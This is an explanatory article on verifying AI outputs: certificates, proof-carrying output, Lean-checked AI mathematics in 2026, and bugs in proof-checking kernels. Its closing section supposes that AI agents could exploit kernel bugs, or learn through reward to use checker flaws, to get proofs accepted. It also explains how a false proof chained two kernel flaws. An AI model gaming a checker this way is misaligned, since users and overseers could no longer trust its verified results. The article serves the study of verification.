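# Making AI outputs checkable so that trust can rest on verification

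## What makes an answer checkable, and what a passed check shows

An AI system can provide something with its answer that lets people or other programs check whether the answer is right. This may be a cited source, a written derivation, a set of tests for a program, or a formal proof in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language). If the check is good enough, the user can rely on the answer without trusting the system that produced it. The idea is older than current AI systems, and most of its vocabulary comes from computer science.

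To find out by hand whether 8,051 is prime, one can divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. The first to divide it evenly is the twenty-third, 83, so 8,051 is not prime. Confirming that answer takes only one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8,051.

If a system answers that 8,051 is not prime and adds the factors 83 and 97, that pair is the *artefact*, which is what comes with an answer so that others can check it. The *checker* is the person or program that examines the artefact and accepts or rejects it. The *specification* is the exact statement of what an answer must satisfy, here that two whole numbers greater than 1 have the product 8,051. Without "greater than 1", the pair 1 and 8,051 would also pass, even though it doesn't show that 8,051 is not prime.

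A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer, and *complete* if it accepts every correct answer that comes with a proper artefact. Multiplying the proposed factors in full is both sound and complete. Checking only the last digits (3 × 7 ends in 1, as does 8,051) is complete but not sound, because it also accepts 73 and 97, whose product is 7,081. The share of wrong answers that a checker accepts is its *false acceptance rate*, which is zero for a sound checker. The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for a passed check to mean what it seems to mean. For 8,051 it includes the specification, the multiplication and the copying of a few digits, but not the system that found the factors.

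### Finding and checking

Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, give the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. Checking a proposed group means looking up only 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the class P contains those it can solve quickly, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Whether P and NP are the same class is still an open problem. Basu and Sabin report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026) that most computer scientists believe they differ, which would mean that for some problems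 finding a solution is harder than checking one.

AI systems have recently produced results on how much harder it is to find an answer than to check one. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, according to Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, *Computational Complexity* (2026). The hypothesis held that a standard puzzle about logical formulas takes exponentially many steps to solve, so finding a solution is less hard there than researchers had assumed. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Researchers have treated it as a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is near, while Fortnow and Gasarch tell their readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. The question matters little to someone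 with an answer to check today, because the gap that counts in practice is between the best known methods for finding and checking answers, and for many problems it remains very large.

A system can show that factors or a group of friends exist by presenting them. Claims that something does not exist, such as that no delivery plan is cheaper than the one on offer, are harder to back up because the obvious check is to go through all the alternatives. Mathematicians have sometimes found a way to avoid this, for example when showing that a number is prime, meaning that it has no factors other than 1 and itself. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher pressed the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to back up its claim that N = 474,397,531 is prime. Its first "yes" rested on a program that it had written and run itself. When the user asked for more, the model supplied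 a Pratt certificate consisting of the factorization N − 1 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³ and the number a = 46,305,020. The checker confirms that a raised to the power N − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by N, and that a raised to the power (N − 1)/p does not for p = 2, 3, 5 and 251. The powers of a therefore leave N − 1 different remainders, none of which shares a factor greater than 1 with N. Since there are only N − 1 nonzero remainders, these include every positive whole number below N, so none of those numbers except 1 divides N.

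Some claims that a plan is the best possible also have short certificates. Suppose that twelve colleagues are to work in pairs, that only some of them get on with each other, and that a program finds five pairs and claims that six are impossible. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a certificate for this claim, which gives each person a numerical label. Every compatible pair must either include someone labelled 1 or consist of two people with the same label, 2 or higher. Suppose four people are labelled 1, three are labelled 2 and the other five are labelled 0. At most four pairs can include a person labelled 1, and the three people labelled 2 can form at most one pair among themselves, so five is the maximum. The user has to follow this argument but does not have to know why a suitable labelling always exists, which is much harder to prove.

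Other answers are harder to check. A proof that no choice of true and false satisfies a given logical formula may be exponentially long, so a checker might never finish even if each step is easy to follow. McConnell and colleagues also mention a round trip through 85,900 cities that researchers certified as the shortest possible. To do so, they had to divide the possible tours into groups and prove a lower bound on the length of the tours in each group. Nobody knows a method that keeps such certificates short in general, and a user who asks an AI system for the best plan will often be able to check only that the plan is feasible.

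### From certifying algorithms to proof-carrying output

Al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra described a partial check on multiplication, but a bug did much to establish the modern practice of making programs justify their answers. In 1991 the makers of LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, added a program that decides whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them such a drawing of a network that the program had said could not be drawn that way. Finding the mistake took days, and it turned out to be in the implementation rather than the published algorithm. Users had accepted a "no" without any justification partly because they knew the algorithm's reputation. The revised program gives a layout with each "yes", and with each "no" it gives one of two small patterns that rule out any such drawing. McConnell and colleagues call a program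 of this kind a certifying algorithm, and by 2010 they knew of more than a hundred.

Proof-carrying code extended the idea to software from strangers. Necula and Lee introduced it for operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), and Necula gave a fuller account in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The owner of the receiving computer publishes a safety policy, which serves as the specification. The producer compiles the program and attaches a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The receiving computer works out from the program's instructions what must be proved, confirms that the attached proof establishes it, and runs the program without further checks. Tampering with the program or the proof usually makes validation fail, and any altered version that still passes is also safe. Necula argues that a digital signature offers less because it shows only who made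 the code, and trustworthy people make mistakes. With proof-carrying code, the receiver has to trust only the safety policy and a simple proof-checking program.

Such a proof covers only what the policy requires. Necula's example is a short machine-code routine that adds up the numbers in a list, and the policy requires it to read only permitted memory and return an integer. A routine that returned 0 for every list would also satisfy that policy.

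*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes proof-carrying output, which applies the scheme to an AI system's individual answers instead of to programs. A named authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate. An input x and an output y comply if φ(x, y) = 1, and the system must supply a proof that they do. In one of the paper's three case studies, the output is a tax calculation. Before acting on it, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the query, the rule, the output, the proof, the time and the version of the checking program in a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards. The ledger is meant to stop anyone from later denying what they relied on, and it does not make the calculation more correct. Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose from their scheme, as well as the questions of whether the inputs are authentic and whether the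 rule itself is right. The proof could therefore be valid even if the taxpayer's documents contained a false figure. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for the actions of AI agents, in which a certificate shows that an action satisfies an agreed rule, without restricting how the agent is built.

Bowers and Ludäscher want to attach evidence to answers in law and science, where formal proof isn't possible. In their legal example, Claude turned four Supreme Court briefs into a map of 40 arguments, with 52 attacks and 40 relations of support between them, and then wrote a program to check the map. The program confirms that every link joins two arguments that exist, but Claude noted that checking legal accuracy would need an expert. The program also reports that the order of the arguments in time is consistent, but the code printed in the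 paper never compares any dates, so this check passes whatever the map contains. The paper does not mention this problem.

### Proof of where an answer came from

Another kind of certificate shows where an answer came from. The blogger vrypan describes someone who receives an AI-written security review and wants evidence that a particular version of a model produced exactly this text from exactly this input. The provider or an auditor can sign a statement saying so, but the reader must then trust the signer. Alternatively, the computation itself can produce a cryptographic proof that anyone can verify, though such proofs still take a lot of computation to generate for the largest models.

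Neither certificate shows whether the review is good. If a model factors 8,051 as 83 × 89, a valid cryptographic proof will confirm only that this model gave this answer. Multiplying the factors gives 7,387, so the answer is wrong. Proof of origin is useful when the reader already has grounds to trust the model and fears only that somebody altered the text or substituted a cheaper model. Cryptography also adds assumptions to the trusted base, chiefly that certain problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. Those assumptions can weaken. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that in December 2026 US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, though without an immediate and widespread threat.

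### How much a passed check is worth

Most checkers outside mathematics are not sound, so that a passed check raises the probability that an answer is correct without making it certain. Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let p be the share of the system's answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and f the false acceptance rate. The probability that an accepted answer is correct is then

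pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and that a checker accepts 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It passes 760 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is correct about 97% of the time. If the checker instead accepts 50% of the wrong answers, 100 of them pass and the figure drops to about 88%, not far above the 80% without a check. The figure also depends on how often the system is right. On hard questions, where perhaps only 20% of the answers are correct, an answer accepted by the better checker is correct about 70% of the time.

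Measuring a false acceptance rate requires a set of answers with known *ground truth*, meaning the correct answer, established independently of the system and the checker. The measured rate holds only for wrong answers like those in the set. If a system can try again after each rejection, and each wrong attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten wrong attempts passes is about 65%. A system that learns what the checker overlooks may get wrong answers through more often. This is why theorists define soundness for the worst case. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* describes models that learn to prove their answers to a verification program, and requires that no model can get the program to accept an incorrect output on any input. A high average score on a benchmark does not give this assurance about an individual answer.

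Checking also costs time or money. As a rule of thumb, a check pays when

probability of error × loss from an error × chance of detecting it > cost of the check.

If 20% of answers are wrong, each wrong answer costs $500, and a check catches 90% of them, the check is worth up to $90 per answer. Its actual value is somewhat lower because the checker also rejects some correct answers, which someone then has to deal with. If the system improves until only 1% of its answers are wrong, the same check is worth up to $4.50 per answer. A user who then stops checking may be acting sensibly, but each remaining error still costs $500 and the user no longer checks for it.

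Checking takes less effort per user when one check serves many people. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *Position*. They point out that much of the reasoning and judgement that models pick up in training can't be compared with a source, because nobody thought it worth writing down. They propose that AI systems set out such reasoning in a reusable form, so that experts can inspect and endorse it once on behalf of later users. An expert's endorsement of a pattern of reasoning may not be nearly as reliable as a check by multiplication.

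Four questions therefore apply to every case below. Does the specification match what the user wants? Is the checker sound and, if not, how often does it accept wrong answers? Does anyone run the check? What must the user still trust once the answer has passed?

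## AI-written mathematics checked in Lean

Mathematical proofs come closer to having a sound checker than anything else AI systems produce. A model writes the proof in Lean, and Lean accepts or rejects it by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote it. In 2026, AI systems began writing such proofs for famous theorems, and some of the proofs are millions of lines long. Once Lean has accepted a proof, the user still has some work to do, mostly to find out exactly which theorem it proves.

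### Statement and proof in a Lean file

A Lean file keeps the statement of a theorem apart from its proof. The multiplication that showed 8,051 not to be prime looks like this:

```
theorem product_check : 83 * 97 = 8051 := by norm_num
```

A theorem in Lean begins with the word "theorem", followed by a name the author chooses, a colon and the statement. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction to the language, explains that everything after ":= by" is the proof. Here the proof is a single command that does arithmetic. An author who has not finished a proof can write "sorry" in its place to mark the gap. If someone changes 97 to 89, the statement is still well-formed, but no proof of it will compile because it is false.

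Commands like this one are shorthand that Lean expands into a full proof, in which every step applies a basic logical rule. The kernel, the small part of the program that makes the final decision, then checks each step. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, described this as translating the argument down to the axioms of mathematics and checking it there. The idea goes back about a century to David Hilbert, who defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "A implies B". Nesterov (2026) notes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that mathematicians adopted the definition but kept writing ordinary prose.

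Lean is based on type theory rather than the set theory that most mathematicians learn. In Lean, a statement is a type, a proof is an object of that type, and the kernel checks that the object has that type. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result that Lean's type theory and set theory can each express the other, provided set theory is given some further axioms. A mathematician can therefore read a theorem proved in Lean in much the usual way.

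Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library, rather than starting from the axioms. By Hales's count, it has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. Human experts review what goes into it. Their review matters more for the definitions than for the theorems, because the kernel checks the theorems' proofs but cannot check that a prime number or an integral is defined the way mathematicians intend.

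### From twenty work-years to eleven days

Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, and the formal version took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In *autoformalisation*, AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. Hales says it became a practical tool in 2026. The table follows his chronology, except for the last row, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI.

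| Date | Group | Mathematics | Scale and human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Math Inc. | Prime number theorem | People stepped in whenever the AI got stuck |
| January 2026 | J. Urban | Much of a standard topology textbook | 130,000 lines in two weeks, in a proof assistant based on set theory |
| March 2026 | Math Inc. | Densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions | About 500,000 lines, later cut to 200,000 |
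| May 2026 | Meta | Large parts of 26 textbooks | About 500,000 lines |
| September 4, 2026 | Anthropic | Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines in 11 days |
| September 8, 2026 | OpenAI | Blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an external force | Announced together with the written proof |
| November 2026 | Axiom Math | Classification of finite simple groups, and three other bodies of work | Four announcements in rapid succession |

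Meta's entry does not belong with the others because, although the code compiled, experienced Lean users soon reported that much of it didn't formalise the books. Meta reported in its paper that 56% of the statements in one book had been formalised, but a reader who went through that book could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Another reader found that the algebraic geometry code proved only what was already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems.

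The later projects have held up much better. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts are satisfied with the Fermat proof and with Axiom's work. It also reports that by November Anthropic could do in 30 hours what had taken 11 days in September. On November 10, a formal proof confirmed Harald Helfgott's theorem that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Helfgott announced the result in 2013, but the first version had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages.

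Individual mathematicians now use the same method on their own papers. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Taylor, who reports having little programming experience, describes getting two joint papers into Lean within a month of a first attempt in February. More than a dozen colleagues have since done the same.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all written by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion"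 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

One reason for their caution was that much of the material had no formal proof. OpenAI warned in its own notes, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." The next day the company withdrew three papers. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had ruined an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction from it. None of the three came with Lean code. A kernel catches this kind of error because the next step no longer follows. Still, all three withdrawals came from one mistake, which is too little evidence to compare error rates with and without Lean. Leech and colleagues also count 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

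Estimates differ on how much of the release Lean had checked. Buzzard writes that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete formal proof at 42%, and Quanta Magazine says that about a third of the results had one. Buzzard's description is the loosest, because "some Lean code" can mean much less than a proof of the paper's main theorem.

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

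Buzzard proposed four questions to ask of any Lean code, above all code written by AI, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The first is whether the formal statement says the same thing as the theorem in the paper. Buzzard illustrates it with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. With the letters changed, it reads:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
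```

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ is different from zⁿ. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it still compiles. The statement that Anthropic's model proved adds the conditions that x, y and z be greater than 0. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) prints that statement in full.

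This slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the resulting statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. If the author had required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, the statement would be vacuously true, and a one-line proof would pass the kernel. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof of "Fermat's Last Theorem" could not tell whether the real theorem had been proved.

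How hard such mistakes are to find depends mostly on how much of the vocabulary is already in Mathlib. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The written proof is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which Leech and colleagues think leaves little room for rigging. Taylor found that about ten hours of classes were enough preparation to check that research papers had been formalized correctly.

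Other statements take far more reading. Mathlib doesn't yet contain the definitions for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and one proposed formal statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of extra code. Axiom's theorem on finite simple groups has been proved, but its statement also takes a lot of reading to check. These groups are the basic components of all finite groups, and the classification lists them all in several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that the theorem's meaning depends on. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

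Buzzard thinks the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong in a way that left the real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because adding groups to the list makes the theorem easier to prove. A definition that covered every simple group would make it trivial. Somebody therefore still has to read the 5,600 lines, though that is much less work than reading a proof that spans tens of thousands of pages.

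Of the 290 theorems in the OpenAI release that come with Lean code, around 38 (about 13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in all cases. The accompanying Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive but smaller result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard has the impression that some formalisations were unfinished on the day of the release and that the company published what it had.

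Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a smaller example of the same thing. An AI model writes the website's content, and the site describes 26 of its Lean files as machine-checked. In November it asked all four questions about those files. Every kernel it tried accepted every file, but AI agents comparing the web pages with the formal statements found thirteen sentences that claimed more than the files proved. The site corrected those sentences.

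### Does the code compile?

The second question is often harder to answer than it sounds. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before the announcement. AI-generated code could in principle delete files, so Buzzard tried to compile the proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. The computer quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that no verdict was possible until the code compiled, and the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled on that machine, but it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling all of Mathlib, as Buzzard reports in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026).

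Very few people have a computer with enough memory to compile this proof, so most users will rely on word from Buzzard or someone else that it compiles. That still requires much less trust than taking 13 million lines of mathematics on faith. Anyone who repeats the test will get the same result, so the next person able to run it would expose a false report.

A different problem for smaller projects is that Lean keeps changing. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files had stopped compiling under the latest release, although nobody had edited them. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions specified which version of Lean to use. The repairs did not change the theorems, but before they were made, a reader who followed the instructions for one of the two files would have seen three error messages instead of the promised proof.

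### Which axioms does it use, and does a second kernel agree?

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and anyone may add one. A file could declare Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the file would compile. Buzzard's third question is therefore whether the code proves the theorem as stated. A command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on gives part of the answer. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and the list also shows any gap left with "sorry". Buzzard also ran the Fermat code through comparator, a tool that tests whether code proves a given statement from permitted axioms only, and the code passed.

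The axiom list can change with the version of Lean, so it needs to be read with care. Under the newest release, the lists for eight theorems on Artificial Wasteland began to include the axiom of choice, one of the standard three, although the site described the theorems as not using it. The statements and proofs in the files had not changed, but Lean had started to fill in one routine step from a different part of its own library. Most mathematicians accept the axiom of choice and would not object to the proofs, but they no longer matched the site's stronger claim.

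Buzzard's fourth question is whether the code exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Such a bug was discovered in 2026. The usual safeguard is to check the proof with kernels written independently by other people, and the latest release of Lean includes four.

By mid-November, nobody had gone through the four questions for many of the OpenAI papers. Buzzard stresses that nothing prevents people from doing so, and sees no reason to expect the tests to fail. The first question takes the most human effort, because it requires someone who knows both the mathematics and some Lean. Leech and colleagues noted four days after the release that no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Without that check, readers can't be sure what a paper's formal proof proves, even if the proof is complete.

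### When the formal proof differs from the written one

In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raised a different objection in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They dispute the idea that a Lean proof made from a paper shows the paper to be right. They separate two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In one, the theorem is already stated in Lean and the AI uses a written proof as a guide to finding a formal one. In the other, the AI must translate a whole text, including every definition, lemma and argument, without changing its meaning. Success at the first task is not evidence of success at the second, because Lean will accept any valid proof of the theorem, including one that has little to do with the text.

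Their simplest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that relied on factoring p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and treating both factors as nonnegative. Both steps are wrong, because the product is −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the result compiled. The theorem is true, but a user who took the passed check as approval of the original argument would be mistaken.

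OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, proves that a smooth flow can develop infinite values in finite time. One step of the proof involves solving an equation Nφ = F for φ, where N is a combination of derivatives, and limiting how rough φ can be. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m by those of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

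Both arguments split F into waves and add up a bound for each frequency k. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by |k|ᵐ. Control over m + 4 derivatives of F means that the original wave is no larger than about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Multiplying these factors gives about 1/|k|³, which has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions, so the bound in the paper follows. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result that sums terms of about 1/|k|⁴, which requires control over one more derivative of F, so it establishes a weaker lemma. The calculation in the paper looks sound, so this is a mismatch between two correct bounds, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof contains an error.

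In their second example, the method also changes. To show that two solutions must coincide, the paper bounds a term involving the pressure using a theorem cited from elsewhere. The Lean proof splits the term differently and uses an easier fact. Its bound contains an extra quantity, and neither bound can readily replace the other. Bastounis and colleagues also show that GPT-6 Astra found each of the two discrepancies in a little over three minutes, once they had pointed it to the right passage. They write that checking by hand was slow and delicate, and that such help may make it practical to compare long proofs with their sources.

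None of this casts doubt on the main theorem. A formal proof establishes its formal statement whatever route it takes, and Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. If that statement expresses what mathematicians mean by blow-up, the proof settles whether blow-up can happen, despite the missing derivative in Lemma 8.6. But Lean has checked a weaker lemma, so someone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in another paper can't rely on that check. The dispute is over which claim Lean has checked. OpenAI describes its code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper, which is fair if "results" means the main theorems but too generous if it includes the lemmas.

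The Fermat proof shows the same pattern without controversy. Asher compared parts of the code with the papers it draws on, using one AI agent to report differences and a second to challenge the report. Some intermediate results covered only the special case the proof needed, and others used different definitions. None of the differences examined pointed to a mistake in the code or the literature.

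Bastounis and colleagues still have a good reason to care about written proofs, because mathematicians learn methods from them and reuse their lemmas, and few will ever read millions of lines of Lean. Buzzard makes a related point about Fermat's Last Theorem. Experts were already practically certain of it, so they learned almost nothing new about the mathematics from the formal proof, and Buzzard's own project still has to produce the promised document in which people can explore a modern proof. If an AI system fixes an error while translating a proof into Lean but doesn't report it, the error stays in the written proof for the next reader. Axiom handled this better in its work on the finite simple groups, reporting 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

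The paper's most sweeping claim is that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. The argument starts from a textbook that defines n as the smallest number for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation is x + y = n, it always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so no such n exists and r has no meaning. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses it silently sets r to 1, and the identity compiles. For equations in enough unknowns, no program can decide in every case whether such a definition makes sense, not even one that could solve the halting problem, the classic example of a question no program can answer.

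The theorem rules out a translator that gets every conceivable text right, but it is a much weaker obstacle to translating any particular paper. A careful translator could require a proof that n exists and reject any text for which it finds none. It would then be sound but not complete, in the sense used for checkers. Human readers face the same limit in the undecidable cases, and mathematicians can still understand each other's definitions. The failures with Meta's textbooks had more ordinary causes, and Lean experts found them quickly by reading the code.

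OpenAI posted six papers, dated December 4, on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the standard sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one exotic sphere exists, and a single counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many such spheres, but for now readers have to rely on the written argument for that stronger result.

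## Errors in proof checkers and the question of what checks the checker

A Lean proof is only as trustworthy as the kernel that accepts it. The kernel is a program that people wrote, and in July 2026 it accepted a proof of something false. Lean's developers spent the following months looking for more errors with help from AI systems. They also added other kernels, one of which comes with a proof that it is sound. In November, mathematicians used that kernel to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

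A soundness bug in a kernel does more damage than a mistake in a single theorem, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Anyone who can get the kernel to accept one contradiction can then prove any statement, true or false.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Carneiro (2024) writes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported such a bug in the kernel of Lean 3 during its entire history. Lean 4 is an almost complete rewrite. Its developers kept the old kernel but added features to make it faster, such as built-in arithmetic for large numbers, and these introduced some bugs. Carneiro found one while trying to prove the correctness of lean4lean, a second checker for Lean written in Lean itself. Ordinary tests tend to miss these bugs because they occur in situations the programmer never considered.

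The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17 and so on, and reaches 1 after 16 steps. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has found one that does not.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. It had no gaps marked "sorry". Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different language, Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. A fix was ready within an hour, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and is chief architect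 at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it.

The proof got past the two kernels because of two unrelated mistakes. Lean's kernel has special rules for types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. It translates these definitions into a simpler form, but the translation dropped some parts before the kernel had checked them. Nanoda checked those parts, but elsewhere it failed to confirm that a name in an expression was the right one. Kumar's file contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and that nanoda wrongly accepted.

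Nanoda's developers had fixed their mistake a week before the report on Lean's kernel, but an older copy of nanoda had accepted the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though the AI model might have seen the public report about nanoda. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied that part of the design.

A mathematician could hardly have hit the bug by accident, because Lean's front end, which turns what people type into input for the kernel, carries out the check that the kernel skipped. Only a program that sent its definitions straight to the kernel could avoid that check, so some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura rejected the idea because users should need to trust only the kernel, and because an attacker has other ways around the front end.

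### Is a second checker worth having?

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (July 30, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, questioned the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and the checker nanoda had just missed this error. Lean stores every proof as an object so that other programs can recheck it, and these objects can take up a great deal of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown and then finding that the spare does not work either.

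Paulson prefers a small kernel. Proof assistants such as HOL Light assume a few basic principles and build complicated types from them outside the kernel, so a mistake in building them cannot produce a contradiction. Lean puts the rules for such types inside the kernel, and the July bug was in those rules. Paulson concedes that building everything from first principles is tedious and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

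New evidence about independent checkers appeared two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped the Lean developers search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. De Moura reports that the search found further programming mistakes and that nanoda caught all of them. The search led to six fixes. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0 describe three of them as addressing soundness problems and a fourth as addressing a possible one.

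An independent checker can therefore catch what the official kernel misses, but this only partly answers Paulson. Nobody had published a false theorem that relied on these mistakes, so nanoda had passed a test but had not yet stopped a real error. Careful users already export a finished proof and recheck it in a separate process, using the comparator tool that Buzzard ran on the Fermat proof. Only one of the six mistakes could have deceived someone who did this with the official kernel alone. The search looked for mistakes in Lean's kernel, so it does not show how many nanoda has. Four of the twelve kernel changes in that release concern self-referring types and their relatives, which bears on Paulson's preference for small kernels.

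A second checker can catch wrong proofs that the first accepts. Suppose each checker accepts one in 1,000 wrong proofs. Out of a million wrong proofs, the first accepts 1,000. If the second checker's failures are independent of the first's, it accepts only one of those 1,000.

Now suppose the checkers share a tenth of their failures, perhaps because one programmer copied part of the other's design. Then 100 wrong proofs in a million pass both checkers for the same reason. Each checker also has 900 failures of its own, and these coincide by chance in about one further case (900 × 900 / 999,900 ≈ 0.8). In total, about 101 wrong proofs get through, or one in 9,900. The second checker has reduced the errors by a factor of about 10 instead of 1,000, and a third with the same shared flaws would hardly reduce them further. In July, lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug in this way.

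Both calculations assume that wrong proofs arrive more or less at random, as honest mistakes do. A capable prover that searches for flaws can choose which proof to submit. If only one wrong proof in a million passes both checkers, a prover that finds it can get it accepted every time. Security then depends on how much work the search takes. If finding a flaw takes a week for each checker, and one proof can use both flaws, the second checker adds about a week of work. Kumar's file combined two flaws this way. Using the current version of every checker helps, because attackers can learn about flaws in older versions from the published fixes.

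It is unclear how often AI systems will try to exploit bugs in proof checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that people worry about this because, in 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs and began to write large Lean proofs, so an agent might look for a bug in the kernel when the proof it was told to write is too hard. Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, has not yet seen an agent try to exploit Lean without being explicitly asked to, and he thinks the apparent examples are publicity stunts. This may not last, since a system trained to get proofs accepted could learn to use any flaw that earned it a reward.

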